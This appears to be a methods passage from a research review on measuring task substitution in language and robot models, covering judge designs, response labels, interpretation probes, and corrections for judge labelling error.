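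| Design | What the judge sees | What it has to do | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement questions | Original message and response | Say whether the response is still a customer message and still ends with a question | Yes to both, so it passes |
| Choice from a list | Original message, response and list of tasks | Choose between correcting, rewriting, answering, translating and "other" | Rewriting |
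| Graded match | Instruction, original message and response | Rate the match between the requested and performed tasks from 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Inferred instruction | Response alone | Write the instruction that probably produced it | "Complain to a shop and ask for a refund" |

Requirement questions are the easiest to check because a reader can see which answer caused a failure, but they detect only the substitutions their author thought of. Adding the question "Does every edit correct a spelling mistake?" would catch this rewrite.

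When a judge picks the performed task from a list, the researcher can count how often a model asked to correct a text rewrote it instead, and how often it answered it. It's best to hide the instruction from the judge, which might otherwise lean towards the requested task. The list needs an "other" option, because without one the judge would have to put an unforeseen task in the nearest category. It must also distinguish tasks as finely as the researcher's definition does.

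Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, provide a model for the graded design. Their system takes recordings of people's screens, keystrokes and mouse movements and works out which tasks the people were doing. A judge then compares the system's description with the real task on a scale that is easy to adapt to written responses:

- 5 for the right intention, product and level of detail
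- 4 for a minor fault in one of these
- 3 for the right general goal with an important part missing
- 2 for a description of only one phase or a vague activity
- 1 for the wrong task

A grade can record a near miss, which a yes-or-no question can't. But a 3 could mean that the model rewrote the message or that it corrected only the first half, so the grade needs a label identifying the error.

Jiang and colleagues also come close to the fourth design, because their system never sees the assigned task. A judge then decides whether the assigned task is among those the system inferred. For 38 recorded work sessions, GPT-5.5 found a match in 94.74% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 89.47%. The same judges gave the system's descriptions average grades of only 3.71 and 3.45 on the five-point scale, so a "match" can evidently be quite loose. The yes-or-no test may also be easier to pass because it considers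 every task the system inferred.

A short response contains far less evidence than an hour of recorded work. A judge that saw only the word "Negative." might infer a question about a review, a blood test or the sign of a number. Showing the judge the input as well would rule out most of these. In the kettle example, a judge that saw both texts would probably write "Reword this message", which is much closer to what the model did than "Complain to a shop and ask for a refund". Inferring the instruction is the most open of the four designs and can reveal tasks nobody expected, but a second judge or a person then has to compare the inferred instruction with the real one.

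In any design, the judge has to be told to ignore correctness. Suppose a model corrects "leeked" to "licked". It attempted the correction and got it wrong, so the response is on task. A judge could easily treat the mistake as a failure to correct the spelling and record a different task. If one wording of the instruction leads to more mistakes than another, this judge would report more task substitution for that wording when only the quality of the work had changed. A judge may also make the opposite error and count a helpful, accurate answer to a customer's question about refunds as on task, even though the model was asked to do something other than answer it.

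An instruction to the judge might read, "Name the operation that the response carries out, even if it does so badly. Do not consider whether the result is correct." Withholding the reference answer helps too, because a judge that has one will tend to compare the response with it. The first criterion in DistractionIF, which asks whether the model executed the main task, could cover both attempting the task and doing it properly, so it would need to be split in two before it could measure the on-task rate. (How often judges make mistakes, and how much their verdicts depend on their own instructions, has to be measured separately.)

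### A usable set of labels

A researcher also needs labels for responses that perform no task at all. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, developed a set for an experiment in which a simulated user reveals a request piece by piece. GPT-4o-mini puts each response by the tested model into one of seven categories:

- answer attempt: a complete answer that could be copied out word for word
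- clarification: one brief question about one aspect of the request
- interrogation: several questions to the user
- discussion: a detailed treatment of the request that doesn't answer, ask or refuse
- hedging: several possible answers, each for a different case
- refusal: declining without asking for anything
- missing: an empty response

Only answer attempts are scored, so asking a sensible question doesn't count as a wrong answer. The labels also make it possible to compare scores by when a model first attempted an answer. In conversations about code and maths, the 15 models averaged 30.9 when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Models that waited had more information, so the higher scores don't prove that waiting made them better at using it.

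These categories are a good starting point, but they describe how a model responds to a request, not which task it performs. If a model is asked to translate a maths problem but solves it instead, the response contains a complete answer, so a classifier could well label it an answer attempt.

Measured rates also depend on how a classifier defines each category. *MAIGO* (2026) uses a version of the same classifier, with a prompt that limits a clarification to one question and fewer than 100 words. A similar classifier in *It Depends* (2025) accepts several questions as clarification, so the two would produce different rates for the same responses. Both could also mistake the corrected kettle message for a clarification, because it is short and contains one question, "Can I have a refund?" A judge needs to see the original message to tell that the customer is asking this, not the model.

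One category can't describe a response that both answers and asks a question, or one that gives a review label and adds an apology. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) instead records separately whether a response refuses, answers or asks for clarification. It counts refusals and requests for clarification only if they are explicit, but it counts any substantive answer, even an uncertain one. The labels below can also be combined, so "partial task" and "added task" are used alongside "on task", and one response can have all three.

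| Label | Rule | Invented response to "Correct the spelling in this message" |
|---|---|---|
| On task | Performs the requested operation on the input, well or badly | Corrects "leeked" to "licked" |
| Partial task | Is on task but covers less of the input than a limit set beforehand | Corrects and returns only the first sentence |
| Added task | Is on task but also does something that would need its own instruction | Corrects the message and drafts the shop's reply |
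| Different task | Performs another operation instead | "Yes, a shop must usually refund a faulty kettle." |
| Refusal | Explicitly declines and doesn't perform the requested operation | "I can't help with complaints." |
| Clarifying question | Asks the user for information and performs no operation | "Do you want British or American spelling?" |
| Missing | Is empty or breaks off before performing any operation | A blank response |
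| Unclear | Fits two labels equally well, even with the input in view | The message with both mistakes unchanged |

The unchanged message is ambiguous because the model may have looked for mistakes and found none, or may have copied the text without checking it.

When more than one label seems to fit, the judge can work through these steps and stop at the first that applies:

1. If the response performs the requested operation anywhere, label it on task, then decide whether it is partial and whether it adds a task.
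2. If it explicitly declines, label it a refusal and note anything else it offers.
3. If it performs another operation, label it a different task and name the operation, even if a question to the user follows.
4. If it only asks the user for information, label it a clarifying question.
5. If it is empty or cut off, label it missing.
6. Label anything else unclear.

A judge should also choose "unclear" whenever it can't decide whether a step applies, as with the unchanged message in the first step.

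The second step covers responses that decline and then offer something else. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, calls such an offer an "executed alternative". For example, a model asked for an insulting message might advise the user to raise the problem politely. The paper also includes implicit refusals, in which the model never says that it is declining. Including them makes sense for studying refusals but would work poorly for detecting task substitution, because almost any response that does something else could count as an implicit refusal. Requiring the model to say explicitly that it is declining distinguishes refusals from task substitution.

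Suppose a judge labels 100 responses and finds 84 on task, 7 that perform a different task, 3 refusals, 2 clarifying questions and 4 unclear. The on-task rate is between 84% and 88%, and the task substitution rate is between 7% and 11%, depending on what the unclear responses are. If 8 of the 84 cover only part of the message, a shop that needs complete corrections can use at most 80 of the 100 responses. Excluding the unclear responses would give a single on-task rate of 87.5%, but this assumes they divide among the labels in the same proportions as the clear ones.

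## Does a model perform the task it says it was given?

The methods described so far infer the performed task from the response. A researcher can also ask the model directly with an interpretation probe, which lists several tasks and has the model pick the one that matches its instruction. For "Say how the reviewer feels", the probe might offer "Decide whether the review is favourable", "Name the reviewer's emotion" and "None of these". A model that picks the first option, which is the task the experimenter intended, could still name an emotion, such as "frustrated", when given the instruction on its own.

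### How the probe works

In the first experiment by Yang and colleagues, each message was a short factual question, and the procedure had five steps:

1. Another language model writes a fresh description of the intended task, so that the tested model can't find the right option by matching words.
2. It also describes a nearby task that differs in substance, as judged by criteria such as the task signature.
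3. The tested model reads the message, the two descriptions and a "none of these" option, in random order, and picks one.
4. It makes this choice six times, in separate calls with new wording and a new order.
5. In one further call, it gets the message alone and answers it. This call never shows the options, so they can't influence the answer.

For the invented question "Who was Mary Shelley's husband?", the right option might be "Give the name of a particular person" and the wrong one "Say what kind of person he was". A model that reads the question the second way would answer "a poet".

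The procedure separates two kinds of failure:

- interpretation failure: the model picks anything other than the intended task, including "none of these"
- execution failure: the model's answer scores below the pass mark

Here, an answer passes if it contains an accepted name for the correct answer, even if only in passing.

### When the reading and the answer disagree

Yang and colleagues asked five open-weight models 6,629 questions from six public collections, for a total of 33,145 question-model pairs. The models misread the question in 4.4% of pairs and failed in 59.5%. The table breaks down the pairs by whether the model misread the question and whether it failed, for all six collections together and for FreebaseQA and GrailQA separately. Some of the shares come from subtracting one published figure from another.

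| Task picked in the probe | Answer | Invented example | All six | FreebaseQA | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Passes | "Percy Shelley" | 39.1% | 74.2% | 9.6% |
| Right | Fails | "Lord Byron" | 56.4% | 23.3% | 82.4% |
| Wrong | Passes | "Percy Shelley" | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Fails | "A poet" | 3.1% | 0.7% | 7.2% |

Yang and colleagues regard the cases in the second row as true failures of capability. The third row contains 32% of all misreadings, and they point out that a score based only on answers would count these cases as successes.

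Counting them that way may be right. A model that answers "Percy Shelley" has almost certainly performed the requested task, whatever it picked in the probe. The "misreading" would then be an error in the probe call that didn't affect the answer.

The failure rates suggest that this happened often. On FreebaseQA, the models failed about 24% of questions after a correct reading and 28% after a misreading. A model that carried a misreading over to its answer would normally name a category and fail. If it always failed in such cases, and the misread questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, only about 5% of misreadings would need to have carried over to produce the 28% (5% + 0.95 × 24%).

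On five of the six collections, the models' failure rates after a correct reading and after a misreading were within five points of each other. On one of these five, SimpleQuestions-Wikidata, the models failed slightly less often after a misreading. WebQSP, the smallest collection, had a gap of 14 points. Over all six, the gap was about nine points, but much of that comes from GrailQA, which had both the most misreadings and the hardest questions.

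Yang and colleagues take these small gaps as evidence that interpretation and execution are separate problems. We would also expect small gaps if the probe were a poor indicator of which task the model goes on to perform. The pass rates can't show which explanation is right, because a wordy answer such as "He was a poet, Percy Shelley" would pass even if the model had set out to name a category. Someone would have to read the answers that followed a misreading and record which task the model performed in each.

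### Differences between models

Within each collection, the model with the most misreadings had 4 to 13 times as many as the model with the fewest. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano had the most in all six collections. Qwen3.6 had the fewest in four, gpt-oss-20b had the fewest in GrailQA, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the fewest in Mintaka, so one overall figure per model would hide some reversals in ranking.

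Part of this spread comes from the order of the options. The table gives the percentage of probes each model got wrong, by the position of the right option.

| Model | Right option first | Second | Last | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.3% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
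| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 3.1% | 4.5% | 24.5% | 10.7% |

Nemotron tended to avoid the last option under all six wordings of the probe. The position of the right description surely didn't affect how well the model had understood the question. Random order spreads this bias evenly over the questions, but the bias still inflates the model's average error rate. When Yang and colleagues kept only the probes with the right option first or second, Mistral had the highest error rate and Qwen3.6 the lowest, and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates fell from 6.2 to 3.8.

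The remaining misreadings are partly predictable. A small predictor trained on the texts rated a misread question as riskier than a correctly read one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar predictor trained on failed answers scored only 51%. This suggests that some questions reliably lead models to the wrong option, although the description of the wrong task could also be responsible.

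### From recognising a task to performing it

A list of options can make a model look better or worse at reading instructions than it is. The list draws attention to distinctions the model might otherwise have missed, such as between a name and a category. It can also suggest a wrong reading that the model would never have come up with, which would explain why so many misreadings on FreebaseQA came with correct answers. One way to test for these effects is to run the answer call with and without the list and compare the on-task rates.

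The wrong options also limit what the probe can detect. Yang and colleagues offered one wrong task per question, so a model that had reconstructed a third task could show this only by choosing "none of these". If it chose the closest description instead, the probe might record that the model had read the task correctly.

The probe and the answer can also disagree by chance. Suppose a model takes "Say how the reviewer feels" as a request for a label 80% of the time, both in the probe and when it answers. If the two calls are independent, they will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Chance was probably a minor problem for Yang and colleagues, because their models always chose the most probable next word. Five repeats of the experiment reproduced the misreading rate for each collection to within 0.07 points. With random sampling, a researcher would need several probes and several answers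 for each instruction.

A more serious difficulty is that a model may recognise the requested task and then perform a different one. Its answer would usually be marked wrong, so the case would be counted in the second row of the table of combinations as an apparent failure of capability. For short factual questions, most cases in that row probably reflect missing knowledge. That share could be very different for inputs that lead a model to perform a different task, such as the passages ending in a question, which GPT-4o mostly failed to translate.

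A researcher can detect such cases by classifying the response as well as running the probe. The counts below are invented and cover 100 requests to translate a passage that ends in a question.

| | Response translates | Response does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Picks "translate" in the probe | 30 | 55 |
| Picks another option | 2 | 13 |

The probe alone would suggest that the model gets the task right 85% of the time, but its on-task rate is only 32%. In 55 of the 68 off-task responses, the model had picked the right option. (Labels from an outside judge would do for the columns, as long as the judge doesn't see the model's choice in the probe.)

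### Robots whose task is visible

The performed task is easier to identify in robot models, because an observer can see which object the arm moves. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen where ten tasks share the same objects and layout. After every step, a program checked whether the robot had achieved the goal of any of the ten tasks. The usual success rate measures only whether the robot achieved the goal of the instructed task.

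They ran each condition from the same 200 starting positions and changed only the instruction. Each position came from the files of one task, which they call its designated task. In one condition, they replaced the designated task's instruction with that of another task in the same kitchen. The table shows the results for two versions of Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, one they trained further themselves and one Nvidia published.

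| Instruction and outcome | Their version | Nvidia's version |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction: designated task completed | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| Another task's instruction: newly named task completed | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Another task's instruction: designated task completed | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| No instruction: any task completed | 63.0% | 43.5% |
| Impossible instruction: any task completed | 61.0% | 73.0% |

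Both versions performed the newly named task about as often as the original one. Without an instruction, they completed the new task from the same positions only 3% and 5% of the time, so the instruction evidently caused them to perform it.

The results in the last two rows are stranger. Robots told to "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red" usually completed an ordinary kitchen task instead. Jang and colleagues tested six models with an empty instruction, and all six moved the robot in every run. π0.5, a model from another family, completed one of the ten tasks in 94.0% of these runs but completed the designated task in only 9.0%. A researcher who saw only the 9.0% might conclude that the robot did almost nothing without an instruction.

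Without an instruction, Nvidia's version most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet, while π0.5 most often put it on the plate. So if a robot is told to put the bowl on the plate and does, that is weak evidence that it followed the instruction, unless the researcher knows how often it would have done so without the instruction.

How much even a valid instruction affects a model's behavior depends on the scene. Jang and colleagues cite an experiment on LIBERO-Object, another set of tasks, where the layout reveals which task the robot learned. When the instruction named a different object, four models, including GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, still went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

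All these instructions used wording from training or broke with it completely. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* tests paraphrases in the same ten-task kitchen. It compares the movements the model plans for each paraphrase with those the model plans, in the same situation, for each of the ten original instructions. A plan counts as a hit if the nearest match is the plan for the right task's original instruction. Guessing would score 10%.

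| Model | Success, original wording | Success, paraphrases | Planned movements nearest to the right task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.8% | 67.5% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% | 51.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 73.6% | 94.1% |

SmolVLA almost never completed a paraphrased task, yet about half of its plans were closer to the requested task than to any other. Many of its failures therefore look like poor attempts at the requested task rather than good ones at a different task. But the comparison always picks a nearest task, even when the plan matches none of them well. Several of the ten tasks also begin by picking up the same bowl, which makes their early movements hard to tell apart. According to the paper, its averages don't imply perfect comprehension in every failed run.

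The swap of internal signals described earlier raised VLA-Adapter's success rate from 60% to 96%. This shows that the difference between the two signals causes the failures, but it is only weak evidence that the language part of the model preserves the right task. The replacement signal already contains the right task, so the swap would have worked just as well if the paraphrase had produced a meaningless signal.

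Another experiment in the paper provides better evidence. It used eight of the tasks to estimate how paraphrasing typically shifts the signal, then removed that shift from the signals for the other two. Removing the shift adds no information about which task is right, yet success rose from 11 of 20 runs (55%) to 18 (90%). With so few runs, the size of the effect is uncertain.

Neither paper shows which task, if any, the robots completed when a paraphrase made them fail. Checking all ten goals during the paraphrase experiment would show how often a robot that failed had completed a different task and how often it hadn't finished any.

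Much of this doesn't carry over to text. The kitchen has ten tasks and a program that recognises each one, while a response to a written instruction could perform any number of tasks that nobody listed. Planned movements are also easy to compare numerically, because a model planning the same task in the same situation should produce nearly the same movements, whereas two good summaries of one review may share few words. These robots learned from demonstrations that each paired an instruction with a completed task, so a chat model, which can ask what the user wants, may not act on an empty instruction as they do.

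The comparison with an empty instruction does carry over to text models. A researcher can give a model the kettle review with no instruction and record what it does. If it usually writes a summary, then a summary in response to "Summarise this review" isn't good evidence that the model followed the instruction.

### Guessing the task and asking about it

So far, the instruction has contained enough information to identify the task. Often it doesn't, and a good assistant has to ask. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measure how well models find out what a user wants, without having them carry it out. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical description of making decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the user's task.)

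Each conversation starts with a vague request from a simulated user. For example, the user might say "I need something to keep him busy" when the real task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The model can ask questions or end the conversation by committing to a task. After every turn, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, including the real one, in a separate thread that never enters the conversation, so the candidates can't suggest questions to ask.

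Dai and colleagues convert the real task's place in the ranking into a score from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − (rank − 1) ÷ 14

They then report the score after the first turn, the change by the time the model commits, and the number of turns it took. If a model first ranks the real task eighth and later second, its score rises from 0.50 to about 0.93, a gain of 0.43 through conversation. Another model might start at 0.93 and commit at once, which gives it the same final score with no gain from conversation.

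A low first score doesn't count as a misreading in the earlier sense, because "something to keep him busy" fits many kinds of toys. First guesses were largely wrong, and conversation didn't always help. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the real task was ranked first when the model committed in 22% of shopping conversations, 28% of those about professional work and 32% of those about computer tasks. Picking at random would give 6.7%. GPT-5.4 committed after one to two and a half turns on average, while the small Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine. All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more reasoning.

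Models that were good at a task didn't always recognise it. The 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on the shopping task when it was fully specified, but when requests were vague, their average ranking scores at commitment ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. On the other two kinds of task, ability explained 43% and 50% of the variation in ranking score between models.

People did better than the models in a smaller shopping test with five products and more specific requests. Fifty participants took the assistant's place, and 48% ranked the right product first, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median. The 11-point lead over the best model has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be chance. The results also depended heavily on the product. Most models nearly always found the right dog treats, but 13 of the 14 never found the right travel mug.

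When the models ranked the products after reading people's conversations, their median rose to 49.5%. They could evidently identify the product once somebody had asked the right questions. A low score after a model's own conversation therefore reflects its questions more than its ability to interpret the answers.

Dai and colleagues also ran a check that would suit any interpretation probe. They had a model rank the candidate tasks without seeing the conversation. It ranked the real task first in 3.2% of the professional tasks and 6.9% of the computer tasks, no more often than chance would predict, so it couldn't identify the real task from the list alone. A probe with three options can be checked the same way, by hiding the instruction and counting how often the model still picks the intended task. If it does in well over a third of cases, some of its correct readings come from the options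 rather than the instruction.

The scores also depend on the simulated user, which reveals its request gradually. When Dai and colleagues made it state the request more openly, the three models they tested did better. Real shoppers produced results close to the simulated ones, with the right product first in 41% and 42% of conversations. But those shoppers already knew what they had bought, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who don't yet know what they want.

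## How reliable are task labels, and how are their errors corrected?

Many of these methods depend on a person or a judge model to label the task that each response performs, and some of those labels will be wrong. If a judge mistakenly labels 5% of on-task responses as off-task, a model that never leaves its task will appear to do so 5% of the time. If the judge makes more mistakes for one wording of an instruction than for another, rewording the instruction can appear to change which task the model performs.

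### Repeatable labels can still be wrong

A researcher can run a judge twice on the same responses and count how often its labels match. Matching labels show that the judge is consistent, but it may have made the same mistakes both times.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested whether AI agents ask for help when a task lacks information they need. A judge model sorted more than 3,600 of the agents' failures into types, and its labels from separate runs had a kappa of 0.928. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two sets of labels with the agreement that chance would produce:

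kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if both labellers assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the labels always match and 0 when they match only as often as chance predicts.

A kappa of 0.928 is very high, but it measures only how consistently the judge agrees with itself. To check validity, Trinh and colleagues read random samples of the judge's labels and revised its instructions until they found no more systematic disagreements. This is a sensible way to improve a judge, but it doesn't estimate how often the final labels are wrong.

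Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found that a model often repeated the same mistake. They removed a necessary step from written explanations and tested whether the model could detect the error in five separate attempts. It missed the omission all five times for 58% of these explanations, so a majority vote would not have corrected the mistake.

Comparing the judge's labels with people's labels is better, but the percentage that match can be misleading when most responses are on task. Suppose people label 100 of 2,000 responses (5%) as off task. One judge answers "on task" every time. Another finds 90 of the 100 off-task responses and wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 on-task responses.

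| | Always "on task" | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Off-task responses found | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| On-task responses wrongly flagged | 0 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Agreement with people | 95.0% | 94.75% |
| Chance agreement | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.61 |

The useless judge agrees with people slightly more often than the useful one. Kappa ranks them correctly, but it also depends on how common off-task responses are. If half of the responses were off task and the useful judge made mistakes at the same rates, its kappa would be 0.85 instead of 0.61. A kappa from an experiment where models often leave the task therefore doesn't apply to one where they rarely do.

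Sensitivity and specificity are more useful for correcting errors because neither depends directly on how common off-task responses are. Sensitivity is the share of off-task responses that a judge labels off task, and specificity is the share of on-task responses that it labels on task. The second judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

Precision, the share of flagged responses that really are off task, depends on how common off-task responses are. The second judge flags 185 responses, of which 90 are off task, so its precision is 49%. If half of all responses were off task, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of about 95%.

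Trinh and colleagues used a second judge model to decide whether an agent's question was about information the task really lacked. Compared with human labels, this judge had a precision of 97% and a recall (sensitivity) of 91%. The recall could be used in a correction formula if the judge's task were the same, but the precision could not.

### How closely judges match people

Published human checks of judges often test something other than which task the model performed. In Hua and colleagues' study, for example, students marked whether answers were correct. Su and colleagues did check a judge of instruction-following, and corrected about 2% of its criteria. This low rate is reassuring, but without separate figures for passes and failures, it has the same weakness as raw agreement.

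A more detailed check comes from Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They planted an error in a model's written reasoning, cut the reasoning off at that point, and had the model continue. They then sorted the continuations into three categories, mostly with the help of a judge model:

- the model followed the error to a wrong answer
- the model openly corrected the error
- the model silently ignored the error and still got the right answer

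Two people labelled 500 of the continuations without seeing the existing labels. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, so the categories were clear enough for people to use consistently. But the paper's original labels matched the human consensus on only 76.0%. Most of the mismatches were continuations originally labelled as open corrections, which both people thought had silently ignored the error. When Jia and Mu merged these two categories, the original labels matched the consensus on 96.2%.

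They also gave the judge four prompts for separating open corrections from silent ones. Depending on the prompt, the judge labelled between 4.0% and 89.2% of the same 15,336 continuations silent. The prompts had names such as "strict bypass" and "strict correction", so they were evidently meant to separate the two categories differently. The labels from one of them matched people's labels on 84% of the continuations checked, compared with 63% for the original prompt.

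The boundary between correcting a text and rewriting it could easily be just as sensitive to the judge prompt. A researcher who reports that rewording an instruction doubled the rate of rewriting should show that the result holds when the judge prompt defines that boundary differently. The counts for the merged categories aren't automatically reliable either. In Jia and Mu's experiment, the number of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer was the same under all four prompts only because they didn't have the judge relabel that group.

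### How the judge's wording changes its labels

Two judge prompts with the same intended meaning can produce different labels. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this for 25 judges, none from OpenAI. Each judge assessed each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. For example, a judge had to decide whether a statement was factually correct under one instruction and whether it was accurate under the other.

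The effect of rewording is the agreement between the two wordings minus the agreement between identical runs. The averages below exclude cases where a judge's identical runs agreed less than 90% of the time.

| Judgment | Possible answers | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Which of two responses is better | A or B | −4.5 points |
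| Which of two passages is more relevant | A or B | −3.4 points |

Llama 3 8B's coherence ratings were repeatable but less stable. The model gave each summary the same rating both times when it received the same instruction twice, but only 66.8% of ratings stayed the same when the instruction changed.

Much of the large effect on coherence came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A judge that rates from 1 to 5 how well the performed task matches the requested one will therefore probably be more sensitive to wording than one that chooses between "on task" and "off task".

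A judge can be unstable even when rewording its instruction barely reduces the agreement between its ratings. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 62.8% of the time when it was reworded. Rewording seems to have had no effect, but the judge was so inconsistent that an effect would have been hard to see.

Agreement between runs can also fall much less than the off-task rate changes. Suppose a judge labels a response off task 40% of the time with one prompt and 60% with another. Two runs with the same prompt will agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), and two runs with different prompts will agree 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Agreement falls by only 4 percentage points, while the off-task rate rises by 20. Conversely, if a judge changes its label on many responses but equally often in each direction, agreement falls and the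 off-task rate stays the same.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect of wording. The study tested five models with five versions of each judge prompt. When the same prompt was run five times, the judges' verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels) of 0.89. With different prompts, the average was 0.40 in the paper's results table and 0.24 in its text. Both figures are well below the 0.80 for people who used the same reworded instructions.

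Their results for yes-or-no verdicts are also hard to reconcile. The verdicts were identical across prompts only 32% of the time, yet the original prompt matched the consensus in 94.7% of cases. Some rewordings may also have changed the question. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the majority choice for that question. At temperature zero, the least random setting, this fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other, so the judges still weren't perfectly repeatable.

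Yagubyan's test of wording is much smaller, covering only 10 questions, and is a poor guide to how often task labels would change. The majority choice changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%), but even if those cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. One of the two prompts also contained step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording. The response pairs were deliberately close in quality, which makes changes more likely.

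Using several prompts can bring a judge's scores closer to human scores. Subasic and colleagues compared the two on three datasets. Averaging the judges' scores over five prompts gave correlations of 0.54 to 0.55 with the human scores, while the best single prompts reached 0.44 to 0.49. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from judging each item five times rather than from varying the prompt. For task labels, a researcher could take the majority label over several prompts, though this won't correct an error that most of the prompts produce.

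A judge's consistency can also depend on how it receives its items. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both through direct calls and through an agent program that handled items in batches of fifty. Its agreement with itself on coherence was 99.8% with direct calls and 68.4% with the agent program. Researchers should therefore check a judge in the setup they will use in the experiment.

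### The arithmetic of false alarms

The loss of agreement doesn't show whether a judge prompt misses more off-task responses or raises more false alarms. Park and colleagues report both kinds of error for three prompts that asked a judge to find errors in explanations. The judge detected between 31% and 90% of omissions, depending on the prompt. Omissions are a useful comparison for task labels because a response with incomplete scope also leaves something out.

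The last column of the table shows how many explanations each prompt would flag if exactly 20% of them contained an omission and the rest had no errors.

| Judge prompt | Omissions detected | False alarms on sound explanations | Flagged when the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 22% |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% | 32% |
| Question aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 58% |

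None of the prompts gives the true rate. The first comes closest, but only because the omissions it misses nearly cancel its false alarms. It would still flag 20% of explanations if none contained an omission.

If a researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity, she can work back from the observed rate to the true one. The judge flags two groups of responses. It correctly flags a share of the off-task responses equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share of the on-task responses equal to 1 minus its specificity:

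observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for accuracy scores from judge models, and it works the same way for off-task rates.

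Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 5% of the responses to the original instruction and 14% of those to a paraphrase. The corrected rates are:

- original wording: (0.05 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 0%
- paraphrase: (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85 = 10.6%

With the original wording, the judge flagged exactly as many responses as it would flag by mistake if every response were on task. An observed rate below 5% would give a negative estimate, which usually means the true rate is close to zero or the specificity estimate is slightly off.

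The most sensitive prompt isn't necessarily the best, because the correction divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which magnifies any random error in the observed rate. For Park and colleagues' three prompts, this divisor is 0.11, 0.59 and 0.40, so the correction multiplies the error by about 9, 1.7 and 2.5. The second prompt, which lists error types, would give the most precise estimate, although it detects fewer omissions than the third.

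### Error rates for each wording

The calculation above assumed that the judge was equally reliable for both wordings. If its specificity is 0.90 for responses to the paraphrase instead of 0.95, the corrected rate becomes (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80, or 5%, and the apparent effect of the paraphrase shrinks by more than half.

One reason a judge's error rates might differ between wordings is that the judge reads the instruction along with the response. It may accept "Frustrated" as on task when the instruction is "Say how the reviewer feels", but reject the same response when the instruction is "Label this review positive or negative". Both instructions request the same task, so the judge should give the response the same task label in both cases.

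The researcher can prevent this by hiding the wording from the judge. She gives the judge the review, the response, and one fixed description of the requested task, such as "State whether the review is positive or negative overall". She also mixes the responses to all the wordings, so the judge never receives a batch from only one. The people who check the judge's labels shouldn't see the wording either.

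To test whether the wording affected an existing judge, the researcher can keep the responses fixed and change only the instruction the judge sees. If the judge flags 6% of the responses with one instruction and 10% with the other, the responses can't explain the difference. She should also repeat one condition to see how much the rate varies by chance.

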